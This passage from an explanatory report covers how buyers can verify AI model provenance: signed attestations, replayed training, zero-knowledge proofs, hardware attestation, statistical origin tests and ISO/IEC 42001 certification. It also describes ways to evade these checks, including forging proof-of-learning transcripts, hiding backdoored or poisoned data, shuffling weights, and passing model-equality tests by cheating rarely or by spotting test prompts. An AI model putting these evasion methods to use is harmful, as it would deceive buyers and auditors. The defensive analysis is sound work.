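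The threat model covers attackers who tamper with the inputs, interfere with the training, alter the results or gain access to the system. The defences work only if the platform's operator is honest, its software has no serious vulnerabilities, nobody breaks out of the isolated environment, and nobody steals the signing key (the prototype uses a single key for all users). Even then, they don't stop a poisoned dataset in the correct format. The platform would train on it and issue an accurate, signed record containing the dataset's hash.

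The bigger obstacle is how much freedom developers must give up. The prototype runs only approved jobs that sort or score images and tables, so the insurer couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model on letters. Leading AI companies constantly write new training code and would be unlikely to accept a fixed set of jobs. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that later versions could run developers' own code inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which software it is running.

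### A gate at the buyer's end

Even good records help only if someone uses them to reject models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every outside model, dataset or package must pass before an organisation trains with it or deploys it.

The gate checks for two sets of claims. Training claims are in-toto attestations, signed through Sigstore, that cover the data, code, software versions, settings and computers behind the model. Release claims, which come in a CycloneDX bill of materials, include the file format, whether the files contain code, the results of malware scans and safety tests, and the permissions the model needs to run. The gate verifies whatever evidence is present, runs its own scans, admits, blocks or quarantines the item, and logs the reasons.

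If the insurer's staff download an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded, the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a copy in a safer format. If the insurer has a sandbox, a sealed-off machine for testing suspicious files, it can load the model there. The model would be blocked if loading it triggered an unexpected attempt to connect to the internet.

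The threat model includes compromised packages, malicious files on model hubs, and forged or missing provenance records. The gate must be able to enforce its rules and keep logs, but Tan and colleagues don't assume that suppliers will provide trustworthy records. They also acknowledge that the gate's scans can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

The evaluation is planned but has no results yet. The plan is to replay a known attack on PyTorch users and to test the gate with malicious files from Hugging Face and deliberately backdoored models. One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models will matter at least as much.

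False alarms could easily make a strict signature gate unworkable. If very few public models have signatures, the gate would block nearly all of them. Staff who need a model urgently would ask for exceptions, and once exceptions became routine, the gate would be a formality. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often false alarms occur, and I expect that rate to determine whether anyone keeps such a gate.

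### When the signer is wrong or lying

A developer can validly sign a poisoned model. The developer may have planted the poison itself, or it may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and the company signed the result and sent it to customers.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, every claim about a model ends with the words "as attested by identity A", whether it concerns a hash, a training process or a test score. The signature proves that A made the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on what A knew and whether A was honest, however detailed the form is.

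The usual reply is that signatures are still worth having because they establish who is responsible for a model. A developer that signed a model can't later deny releasing it or blame the download site, and buyers who catch the developer lying can stop trusting everything it signs. This argument is strong for companies with a reputation to protect but weak for people like Mir2k, who can open a new account in minutes. A subtle backdoor may also never be traced to anyone.

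The Coalition also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which seems almost backwards. A signature protects a producer if somebody else altered the model afterwards, but it is strong evidence against the producer if the fault was already there when the model was signed.

The ability to recall affected models is a stronger reason to keep records. OpenSSF's GUAC tool gathers attestations from many sources and maps the dependencies among the items in them. Maruseac describes marking a dataset as unfit and getting a list of every production model trained on it. Nobody could produce such a list for LAION-5B. If the insurer's data broker discovered doctored letters in its files, it could use such a list to alert the affected customers the same day.

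Recall requires every developer along the chain to have recorded its inputs truthfully. If even one fine-tune is undocumented, recall will miss everything derived from it. A developer intent on sabotage would leave the poisoned dataset off the list, so recall works much better for accidents and sabotage by outsiders than for dishonest developers.

### If signatures become forgeable

All of these methods assume that nobody can forge a signature. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms and did not mention signatures, so it is unclear whether model signing is affected.

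The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. They support moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, because the US post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

If a common signature scheme were broken, an attacker could publish an altered model in NVIDIA's name and it would pass the buyer's signature check. Hashes would still reveal the change as long as the hash function remained secure and the buyer got the hash from somewhere the attacker couldn't change.

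Existing signatures would become doubtful as well, because a forger could backdate a new one. An independent copy of a public log could show that a signature existed before the break. Without such a copy, developers would have to sign their models again under a new scheme, and many models no longer have a developer willing to do so.

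## Checking how a model was made

Signed records don't help much against a developer who is willing to sign a false one. Researchers have tried four ways to check a developer's account of how a model was trained: re-running parts of the training, requiring a mathematical proof, getting evidence from the hardware, and comparing the finished model with other models. Each method replaces trust in the developer with some other assumption, and attackers have already broken a few of these.

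### Re-running parts of the training

A developer that keeps good records can give a checker everything needed to repeat its training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this record a training transcript. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and a series of checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the checker repeats only a few segments. For each segment, it loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

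Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that a developer could prove it had trained a model and not stolen it. They argued that forging a transcript should take at least as much computation as training the model. The comparison turned out to be the weak point, because repeating the same training produces slightly different weights. The checker therefore has to accept any checkpoint within some distance δ of its own result.

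Fang, Jia and colleagues exploited this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). In simplified form, a thief draws a path from random weights to the stolen model and cuts it into steps shorter than δ/2. The thief also declares a learning rate so low that real training would move the weights by less than δ/2 per step. The checker's result and the fake checkpoint are then always less than δ apart, so every segment passes. Checkers who saved effort by re-running only the largest updates were even easier to fool, because the thief could actually compute those few and fake the rest.

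In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a more ambitious goal, which they called proof of training data. A developer should pass the checker's tests, with high probability, if and only if it reported the dataset truthfully. They had the developer commit to the random seed before training, so that it couldn't pick a convenient one afterwards. They also used the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint does no better on the data reportedly used just before it than on other data, the developer's training transcript is probably false.

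These tests caught the known attacks on proof-of-learning, but they are weak at detecting undeclared training data. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show the expected traces of all the declared data even if it also trained on undeclared poisoned data.

A developer can also hide earlier training in the starting weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who first trains on a private dataset, then presents the result as the starting point and keeps an accurate transcript of the training after that. A checker can rule this out if the run is supposed to start from random weights and the developer committed to the seed. But a fine-tuned model starts from somebody else's model, so its transcript can't cover how that model was trained.

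### Replay without a tolerance

By 2026 researchers had found a way to remove δ, at least for small models. Honest runs differ because different chips add numbers in different orders and round after every addition, which can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

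In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a software library they wrote that fixes the order of operations on every supported chip, which slows computation somewhat. They also fixed the order of the training data, however many machines share the work. The company Gensyn used the library to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Anyone can replay any training step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics card or a recent Mac and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published all the pretraining data, the code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

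Requiring replayed steps to match exactly stops the attack that uses tiny fake steps, but a checker who replays only a sample can still miss an altered step. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer secretly altered 10 of them. A checker who replays 1,000 steps at random has about a 90% chance of missing all 10, since (1 − 0.01)^10 ≈ 0.90. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the checker would have to replay about 26,000 steps. Even a few altered steps could matter, because a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents.

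Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check individual steps until they have covered the whole training run. This could work for a famous open model, but it's less clear who would volunteer to rerun the fine-tuning of a claims-sorting model.

A checker can also concentrate its sampling on stretches of training that look odd. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the company doing the fine-tuning seals a record of the model's error and the size of each update as it goes, and the checker uses this record to find those stretches. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% when the company had cheated by changing the learning rate. When it had cheated by skipping updates in a way that didn't look odd, the audit took 38% longer.

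Unlike Gensyn, most companies won't publish their data. Liu and Sharma try to avoid the need for it by having a program fingerprint the weights after every update and add each fingerprint to a signed chain. The program combines the weights in fixed random proportions and hashes the result. Altering only a few weights will change the fingerprint. To keep it the same, a cheat would have to alter many weights at once, which occasional replays are more likely to expose.

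The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter run, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%, which would be manageable for a company.

The developer owns the machine that makes the fingerprints. The practical version of the system signs the chain with an obfuscated program, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't copy, change or imitate that program. This is a lot to assume about a developer with millions of dollars at stake, because attackers have broken most published schemes for hiding a key inside software they control.

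Even a perfect replay can't detect poison in the declared data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a checker that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. The developer first publishes commitments to its data and weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a set of numbers without revealing them. The developer then proves that training the committed starting weights on the committed data produces the committed final weights.

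The checker can use a random test to detect an error anywhere in the calculation without repeating it. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and there is an old test for checking such multiplications. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B, and if even one entry of C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Modern proofs use more elaborate tests of this kind and keep A, B and C hidden behind commitments.

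The developer's side requires much more computing. Xia, Wang and Xu (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proofs use whole numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes, which fits on one processor only because the software processes one layer at a time.

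*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved training steps this way for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest so far. The proofs cover low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. Across six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on one training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

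Xia and colleagues later measured the same software. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step itself, depending on the length of the text. With 13 billion parameters and a long text, proving one step took 327 seconds.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the insurer's 40,000 letters, assuming each is about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) long and a 7-billion-parameter model trains on them one at a time. By Xia and colleagues' measurements, one pass through the letters on a single processor would take about six minutes without proofs and 35 days with them. Checking the proofs would take about eight days. At the much faster speed that Liao and colleagues report, checking would still take about a day.

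The insurer owns the letters, so if it hired another company to do the fine-tuning, it could check the work far more cheaply by repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof is worth considering only when the developer has to keep something secret from the checker. Newer systems may reduce the cost of these proofs. Xia and colleagues report that one, described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), needs 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and can combine the proofs of a whole run into one that takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. They found no model size for those times.

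Proofs of LoRA don't cover the training of the original model, which used most of the data. Proofs of training that changes all the weights cover much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier system, Kaizen, as needing 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters. A large language model has thousands of times as many parameters and is trained over very many steps.

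Liang and colleagues' system proves how a finished model scored on a test, though their paper's title describes a "proof of training" for large language models. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score. This is a good way to stop a developer from tuning a model to a known test. The system also handles 13 billion parameters, and the work required doesn't grow with the length of training. But the proof shows nothing about how the developer made the model, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

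A proof can also fail because of a programming mistake. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked version of the public code for zkLLM, a system for proving that a provider ran a model correctly. The code did not tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after the weights were changed. The mathematics was sound, but a buyer relying on that code would not have been protected against a swapped model.

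### Evidence from the hardware

A trusted execution environment is much faster, because the processor does the ordinary calculation and only adds a signed statement about the software that performed it. Suppose the insurer rents a server and wants to know that it is running the approved program. The attestation goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
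2. The insurer sends the server a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip loads the program into its protected area and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the challenge. If the program also uses a graphics processor, that chip supplies evidence of its own.
5. The insurer checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent. Otherwise the server could replay an old attestation.
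6. It compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it can send a secret, such as a decryption key, that only this protected area can open.

The insurer no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. In October 2025 researchers showed that this design can fail. Their attack, TEE.fail, used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap a server's memory and extract signing keys from Intel's protected environments. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation that passes verification, even if the program never ran in a protected area. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest cloud company or developer has.

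A measurement also shows only which program is running, so somebody has to review the program first. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* notes that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights still has that function after attestation.

One of two recent specifications that build on this kind of evidence is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the Linux Foundation, which took it on in August 2026. A TRACE record is a signed file that links the environment in which an AI agent ran, the agent's software, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. A company could give the record to a customer or regulator as evidence of how it handled confidential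 data.

The other specification is OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026. It lets a developer send encrypted weights to a customer and control where the customer can unlock them. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software and hardware. A separate service, the key broker, runs an exchange like the one above and releases the decryption key only if everything matches the manifest. The customer's system must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the system must stop running the model and erase the key.

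The public demonstration does not test any of this on real hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the demonstration runs the broker and the model's program as one ordinary process on the user's computer, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for graphics processors. They show that the program rejects a measurement that isn't on the list, but not that a chip can keep the weights secret.

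OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 processor and on AMD and Intel servers. Pogorelec adds that no one can tell from a valid signature whether the signing key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

Both specifications mainly cover where and how a model runs, not how it was trained. The manifest identifies the weights by their hash and can refer to the developer's signature, but a poisoned model would unlock in the same way. The manifest was also designed to protect the developer from its customers, so the insurer would gain less from it than the supplier would.

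Developers could use the same hardware during training, so that the chip signs the build record instead of the developer. That would be much stronger evidence, but it would still depend on the keys staying secret. For a large model, the evidence would also have to cover thousands of chips and the connections between them for months.

### Statistical tests for a shared origin

The first three methods require the developer's cooperation and usually have to be in place before training starts. Statistical tests can be run after training, even if the developer objects. They check for similarities between two models that would be very unlikely if the models had separate origins.

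*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' weights to test whether the models were trained independently. The test relies on the fact that shuffling a model's internal units, along with the weights attached to them, does not change the model's behavior. If two models started from separate random weights, the real order of the first model's units should match the second model no better than a shuffled order does. If one model descends from the other, the real order usually matches much better.

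The tester makes many shuffled copies of one model, measures how similar each copy is to the other model, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the real model) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If none of 99 copies is as similar as the real model, p is 1/100. A tester who treats p ≤ 0.01 as evidence of a shared origin will wrongly flag at most 1% of independent pairs, whatever data their developers used. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models this way and identified every related pair.

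A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units before release, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that first works out which units correspond and then compares them. It still worked after shuffling and even after individual layers were retrained, but unlike the basic test, it doesn't give an exact error rate. Neither test shows which of the two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Comparing weights can also miss distillation, because a distilled model can start from new random weights.

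If the developer keeps a model's weights private, the tester can only compare the model's answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspected parent and child the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The test then checks whether they agree significantly more often than the child agrees with unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships that the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real relationships.

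These results are good enough to start an investigation but not to settle one, because up to a tenth of the accusations were wrong. The tests covered only models with at most 4 billion parameters whose origins nobody was trying to hide. Tests of this kind also require access to the suspected parent, so they cannot show that a model has no other parents.

### Is the service running the model it names?

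For a hosted model, the insurer's question is whether the provider's answers come from the model on the invoice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculate:

D = (average match among the provider's answers) + (average match among the trusted answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups)

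The match between two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero. If the average matches within the groups were 60 and 62 (invented figures) and the average between them were 55, D would be 60 + 62 − 2 × 55 = 12. To find out whether 12 is unusually large, the tester repeatedly pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates D.

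The test detected a typical substitution or alteration 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Some of these providers may have only compressed the model or changed a setting.

A provider can defeat the test by cheating less often. If it sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model, D falls to about a hundredth of its full value, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution. A provider that recognises test prompts will pass every time, and a backdoored copy of the model would probably pass too.

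The test also needs a trusted copy of the model. The insurer can get one for an open model, but for a closed model it can only compare a reseller's service with the developer's, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study of shadow APIs. If the developer itself swaps the model, the insurer has nothing to compare it with.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that providers sign every answer instead. The signature would cover the answer, the prompt and the hash of the weights, and would link back through other signed records to the training data. This would catch anyone who altered an answer on its way to the insurer. But the provider controls the signing keys, so a dishonest one could run a cheap model and sign its answers with the expensive model's hash. The proposal includes a field for a hardware attestation, which would make this harder. The proposal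 is one person's draft, which expires on 2 October 2026, and is not an adopted standard.

The table compares what each method can establish about the five provenance claims when its assumptions hold.

| Claim | Re-running the training | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the model | Some evidence of who trained it | No | No | No |
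| Nobody has changed it since | Yes, if it matches the final checkpoint | Yes, if it matches the commitment | Yes, if the attestation includes the weights' hash | No, small changes can escape |
| Which earlier models it derives from | Back to the starting weights | Back to the starting weights | Back to the starting weights, if training ran inside it | Often, but only for parents the tester can check |
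| Which data its developers used | Yes, for the steps somebody replays | Yes, as a commitment to hidden data | Identifies the files, if training ran inside it | Weak evidence at best |
| What process they used, and who controlled it | The process, for the steps somebody replays | The calculation, but not who controlled it | The program, if training ran inside it, but not who controlled it | No |

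## How ISO-style certification works and why it might make a claim credible

The insurer can't replay its supplier's training run and has no right to read the supplier's logs, but it can ask for a certificate from an auditor who has been inside the company.

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance. An auditor can certify a company only against requirements, because guidance is optional. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework has a similar purpose, but Sigman (2025) notes in *ISO 42001* that the framework has no internationally accepted certification.

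An auditor gathers evidence about an organisation and compares it with the requirements. If the organisation meets them, it gets a certificate. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation means another independent body has formally recognised the certifier as working to international standards.

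### Who checks whom

ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company that calls itself "ISO-certified" got its certificate from somebody else. That somebody is a certification body, which charges the applicant a fee. Each organisation in the chain has its own standard to meet:

| Who has to meet the standard | Who checks them | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A company that develops, sells or uses AI | A certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 |
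| The certification body | An accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 for all management systems, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| The accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Anthropic (2025), for example, got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certification body that the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited.

To accredit a certification body, the accreditation body reviews its procedures and watches its auditors carry out a real audit, and it repeats the process every year. India's accreditation body, NABCB, publishes the form it uses for the document review, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The form lists the requirements of both standards. Beside each requirement, the certification body names which of its own documents addresses it, and NABCB's assessors mark yes or no.

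No higher body oversees the accreditation bodies, so they evaluate one another. Since January 2026 they have done this through a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation. It replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and a similar organisation for laboratories, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2025).

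A certification body can also work without accreditation. ISO points out that this doesn't necessarily make it disreputable, but nobody independent has confirmed its competence. Sigman, who works for Schellman, describes an organisation that claimed to be the first with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before ISO had published the final draft of the standard. A buyer can look up a certificate in CertSearch, an online database that contains only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*.

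### What a certificate can be about

A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its policies and controls. A company can have a good procedure for choosing training data and still choose a bad dataset, so the certificate is not evidence that any particular model is good. ISO's rules are meant to prevent people from mistaking it for a product certificate. A certified company must not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, and every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

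A product certificate, such as the US Energy Star label on a refrigerator, certifies the product itself. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 explains that a product certifier can reuse the results of a management-system audit to avoid testing the same thing twice (ISO, 2025).

ISO/IEC 42001 is not used to certify what one person knows, as some other certificates are. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a sole trader could get a certificate for how they manage an AI system, but not for their own competence.

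Many American suppliers offer a SOC 2 report instead. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and gives its opinion in the report. Accountants call this an attestation, but it is different from a machine-readable attestation. The criteria contain no specific requirements for AI, though a supplier can ask the accountants to examine some AI controls too.

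The cheapest option is for the supplier to declare that it meets a standard. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-certification and notes the conflict of interest, though audits and legal liability can reduce it.

| Document | Who issues it | What the insurer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | Certification body | The supplier has suitable procedures and followed them in the cases the auditors sampled |
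| Product certificate | Certification body | This version of the model met the listed requirements |
| Personal certificate | Training or certification body | One of the supplier's engineers passed a course or an exam |
| SOC 2 auditor's report | Accounting firm | What the accountants thought of the supplier's controls |
| Self-declaration | The supplier | The supplier is willing to say in public that it meets the standard |

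### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit from start to finish

Suppose the insurer's supplier applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supplier has 30 people working on AI, and it develops models, sells them and uses AI in its own offices.

The supplier first proposes a scope, the part of the organisation that the certificate will cover. ISOQAR, a British certification body, advises applicants in its *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) to name their role (such as AI developer or AI user), the activities covered and where those activities end. One of its sample scopes covers a single online platform that a few sales and marketing managers use to check sales data.

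The AIQI Consortium confirms that a scope can be as small as one department. The supplier could therefore get a certificate for its office chatbot and leave out the team that trains its models. Including the claims-sorting model while leaving out the people who choose its data would be harder, because the certification body must ensure the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

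The supplier also assesses its risks and the effects its AI could have on people, then decides which of the standard's 38 controls it needs. It lists them in a document called the statement of applicability. (What those controls require for datasets and models is a separate matter.)

In Stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents. They check whether the scope, the policies, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability describe a system that would meet the standard if people followed it. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, estimates that this takes one or two days. The auditors report any weak points, and the supplier typically has 4 to 12 weeks to fix them.

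In Stage 2 the auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether people follow the system. Tamura, who also works for Schellman, says this stage takes from three days to more than nine. The auditors are partly confirming that the supplier keeps to its own policies, so the value of the check depends heavily on how demanding those policies are. They must also check that the supplier has identified the controls its risks call for, which should stop it from choosing a very easy set.

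Auditors check samples because they don't have time to check everything. Suppose the supplier has bought 60 datasets and its policy requires a record of where each one came from, approved by a second person. An auditor might pick eight datasets at random, ask for their records and question whoever approved them. If six of the 60 lack a proper record, the sample has about a 59% chance of including at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is about 13%.

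This kind of sampling usually finds repeated lapses in a supplier's practices but can easily miss a single bad dataset. Auditors also check the record of a dataset's origin, not the data itself. The certification body has to tell the supplier, at the closing meeting and in the written report, that it worked from a sample and that the result is therefore uncertain.

The auditors report each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the supplier has corrected any major nonconformities, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. People who took no part in the audit then make the final decision on certification.

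The company Auditdata has put its certificate online. *Certificate No. 450027* (2026) lists 2 April 2026 as the last day of the on-site audit and 9 April as the date of the decision. It expires three years later, and the first follow-up audit is due within one year. It covers the use of AI in developing and running products, in consulting and in internal processes, according to version 02 of the statement of applicability. A customer interested in an AI feature in Auditdata's own software would have to ask whether this scope includes it.

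The follow-up audits, which certification bodies call surveillance, happen at least once a year. They take about a third as long as the first audit and cover only a sample of the controls. Between audits, the supplier must report major changes without delay, and the certification body can visit unannounced if it receives a complaint. A full audit in the third year renews the certificate.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, got its ISO 42001 certificate in November 2024 for four named AI services. Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, reports that the audit a year later produced no findings. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, also had no findings, for the second year running.

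Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT-5 by default and can also use Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft reviews the security and privacy of outside model providers before adding their models, and supplier management is one of the areas the audit covers. The certificate therefore gives customers some assurance about how Microsoft vets its suppliers, but no information about how OpenAI trained GPT-5.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

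ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about a year and a half after the standard it supports. By then, certification bodies working under the general rules for management systems had certified companies such as Anthropic and AWS.

As reproduced by NABCB, the new standard requires each auditor to have:

- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work involving AI;
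- at least 24 hours of training that covered audits of AI management systems;
- practice from at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits, within the past five years.

One year of AI experience is not much for judging how a company trains large models. The standard partly compensates by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand machine learning, data quality, bias, and the AI systems in the certificate's scope. The certification body can also bring in technical experts to advise the auditors. The team's leader should have experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but so few people had any in 2025 that audits under the older information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, count instead during a transition period that can run into 2027.

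The standard also sets how long an audit should take. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* reproduces the figures, which depend on how many people work with AI and what the company does with it. For a company with 26 to 45 such people and several roles, like the insurer's supplier, the estimate is 11.5 auditor days before any adjustment for complexity. Two auditors would finish in under six working days, including writing the report. In that time they could read many policies and interview most of the important people, but not trace the history of every dataset.

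Several rules are meant to keep auditors independent. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits under some other name. Auditors can tell a client that something needs improvement, but not how to improve it. Someone who has worked as a consultant for a client is usually kept off that client's audits for two years. The certification body also needs insurance or something equivalent, proportionate to its clients' turnover.

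### When a certificate is evidence

ISO recommends certification as a way "to add credibility". A certificate supports a claim to the extent that it is harder to get when the claim is false, so one that every applicant gets provides no support, however long the audit took.

In this example with invented numbers, 800 out of 1,000 vendors are sound, meaning that what they claim about their models is true. A buyer who picks a vendor at random can be 80% confident that it is sound. All 1,000 vendors apply for a certificate. The lenient and strict auditors in the table both pass 95% of the sound vendors, but the lenient ones also pass 70% of the unsound vendors, while the strict ones pass only 10%.

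| | Sound | Unsound | Chance that a vendor in this row is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Certified by lenient auditors | 760 | 140 | 760 / 900 ≈ 84% |
| Certified by strict auditors | 760 | 20 | 760 / 780 ≈ 97% |

The same calculation works for any starting point if the buyer thinks in odds:

odds after seeing the certificate = odds before × (share of sound vendors certified / share of unsound vendors certified)

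The odds start at 4 to 1. A certificate from a lenient auditor multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, raising them to 5.4 to 1. A certificate from a strict auditor multiplies them by 9.5, raising them to 38 to 1.

Almost all the value of certification comes from turning unsound vendors away. If the lenient auditors passed every sound vendor instead of 95% of them, the buyer's confidence would rise only from 84% to 85%. Real figures for how often unsound vendors pass would be hard to get, because somebody would have to find out independently which certified vendors were unsound.

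An audit with no findings, like those at AWS and Microsoft, could mean that the company is very well run or that the auditor is undemanding. It is stronger evidence of a well-run company if the same auditors regularly find faults elsewhere.

In this example, if every vendor applied, lacking a certificate would be stronger evidence against a vendor than having one would be in its favor. The lenient auditors refuse 40 sound vendors and 60 unsound ones, so a vendor without a certificate would have only a 40% chance of being sound. If most vendors have never applied, the lack of a certificate is very weak evidence.

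The fraction also depends on the claim. A supplier with no procedure for vetting data brokers would probably struggle to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if its auditors did their job, so the certificate is decent evidence that the supplier has such a procedure. But if a broker had slipped poisoned letters into a dataset and nobody at the supplier knew, the supplier would be just as likely to get the certificate as if the data were clean. The fraction is then 1, and the certificate should not change the buyer's confidence that the model has no backdoor.

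A supplier that fails an audit can correct the faults and try again, so a determined applicant will usually get a certificate eventually. The certificate is still credible if the supplier has really fixed the faults. Cihon and colleagues count this as a benefit, because companies have more reason to improve when they can show the improvement to customers who value it. That incentive disappears if a company can get the same certificate by pretending to improve.

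### The argument in five premises

In 2021, Cihon and colleagues reviewed research on certification and the AI schemes that then existed. They found schemes for AI systems, people and whole organisations but none for the management of processes, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled. Their review contains most of the argument that a certificate can make a supplier's claim credible, although they don't set it out as a list:

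1. Buyers cannot check the claim for themselves.
2. Auditors can see more than buyers can.
3. What auditors see bears on the claim.
4. Auditors report truthfully.
5. Buyers read the certificate for what it covers.

An auditor who sees too little, looks at the wrong things or keeps quiet about faults will pass vendors that should fail. Buyers can also misread a certificate and rely on it for a claim that nobody audited.

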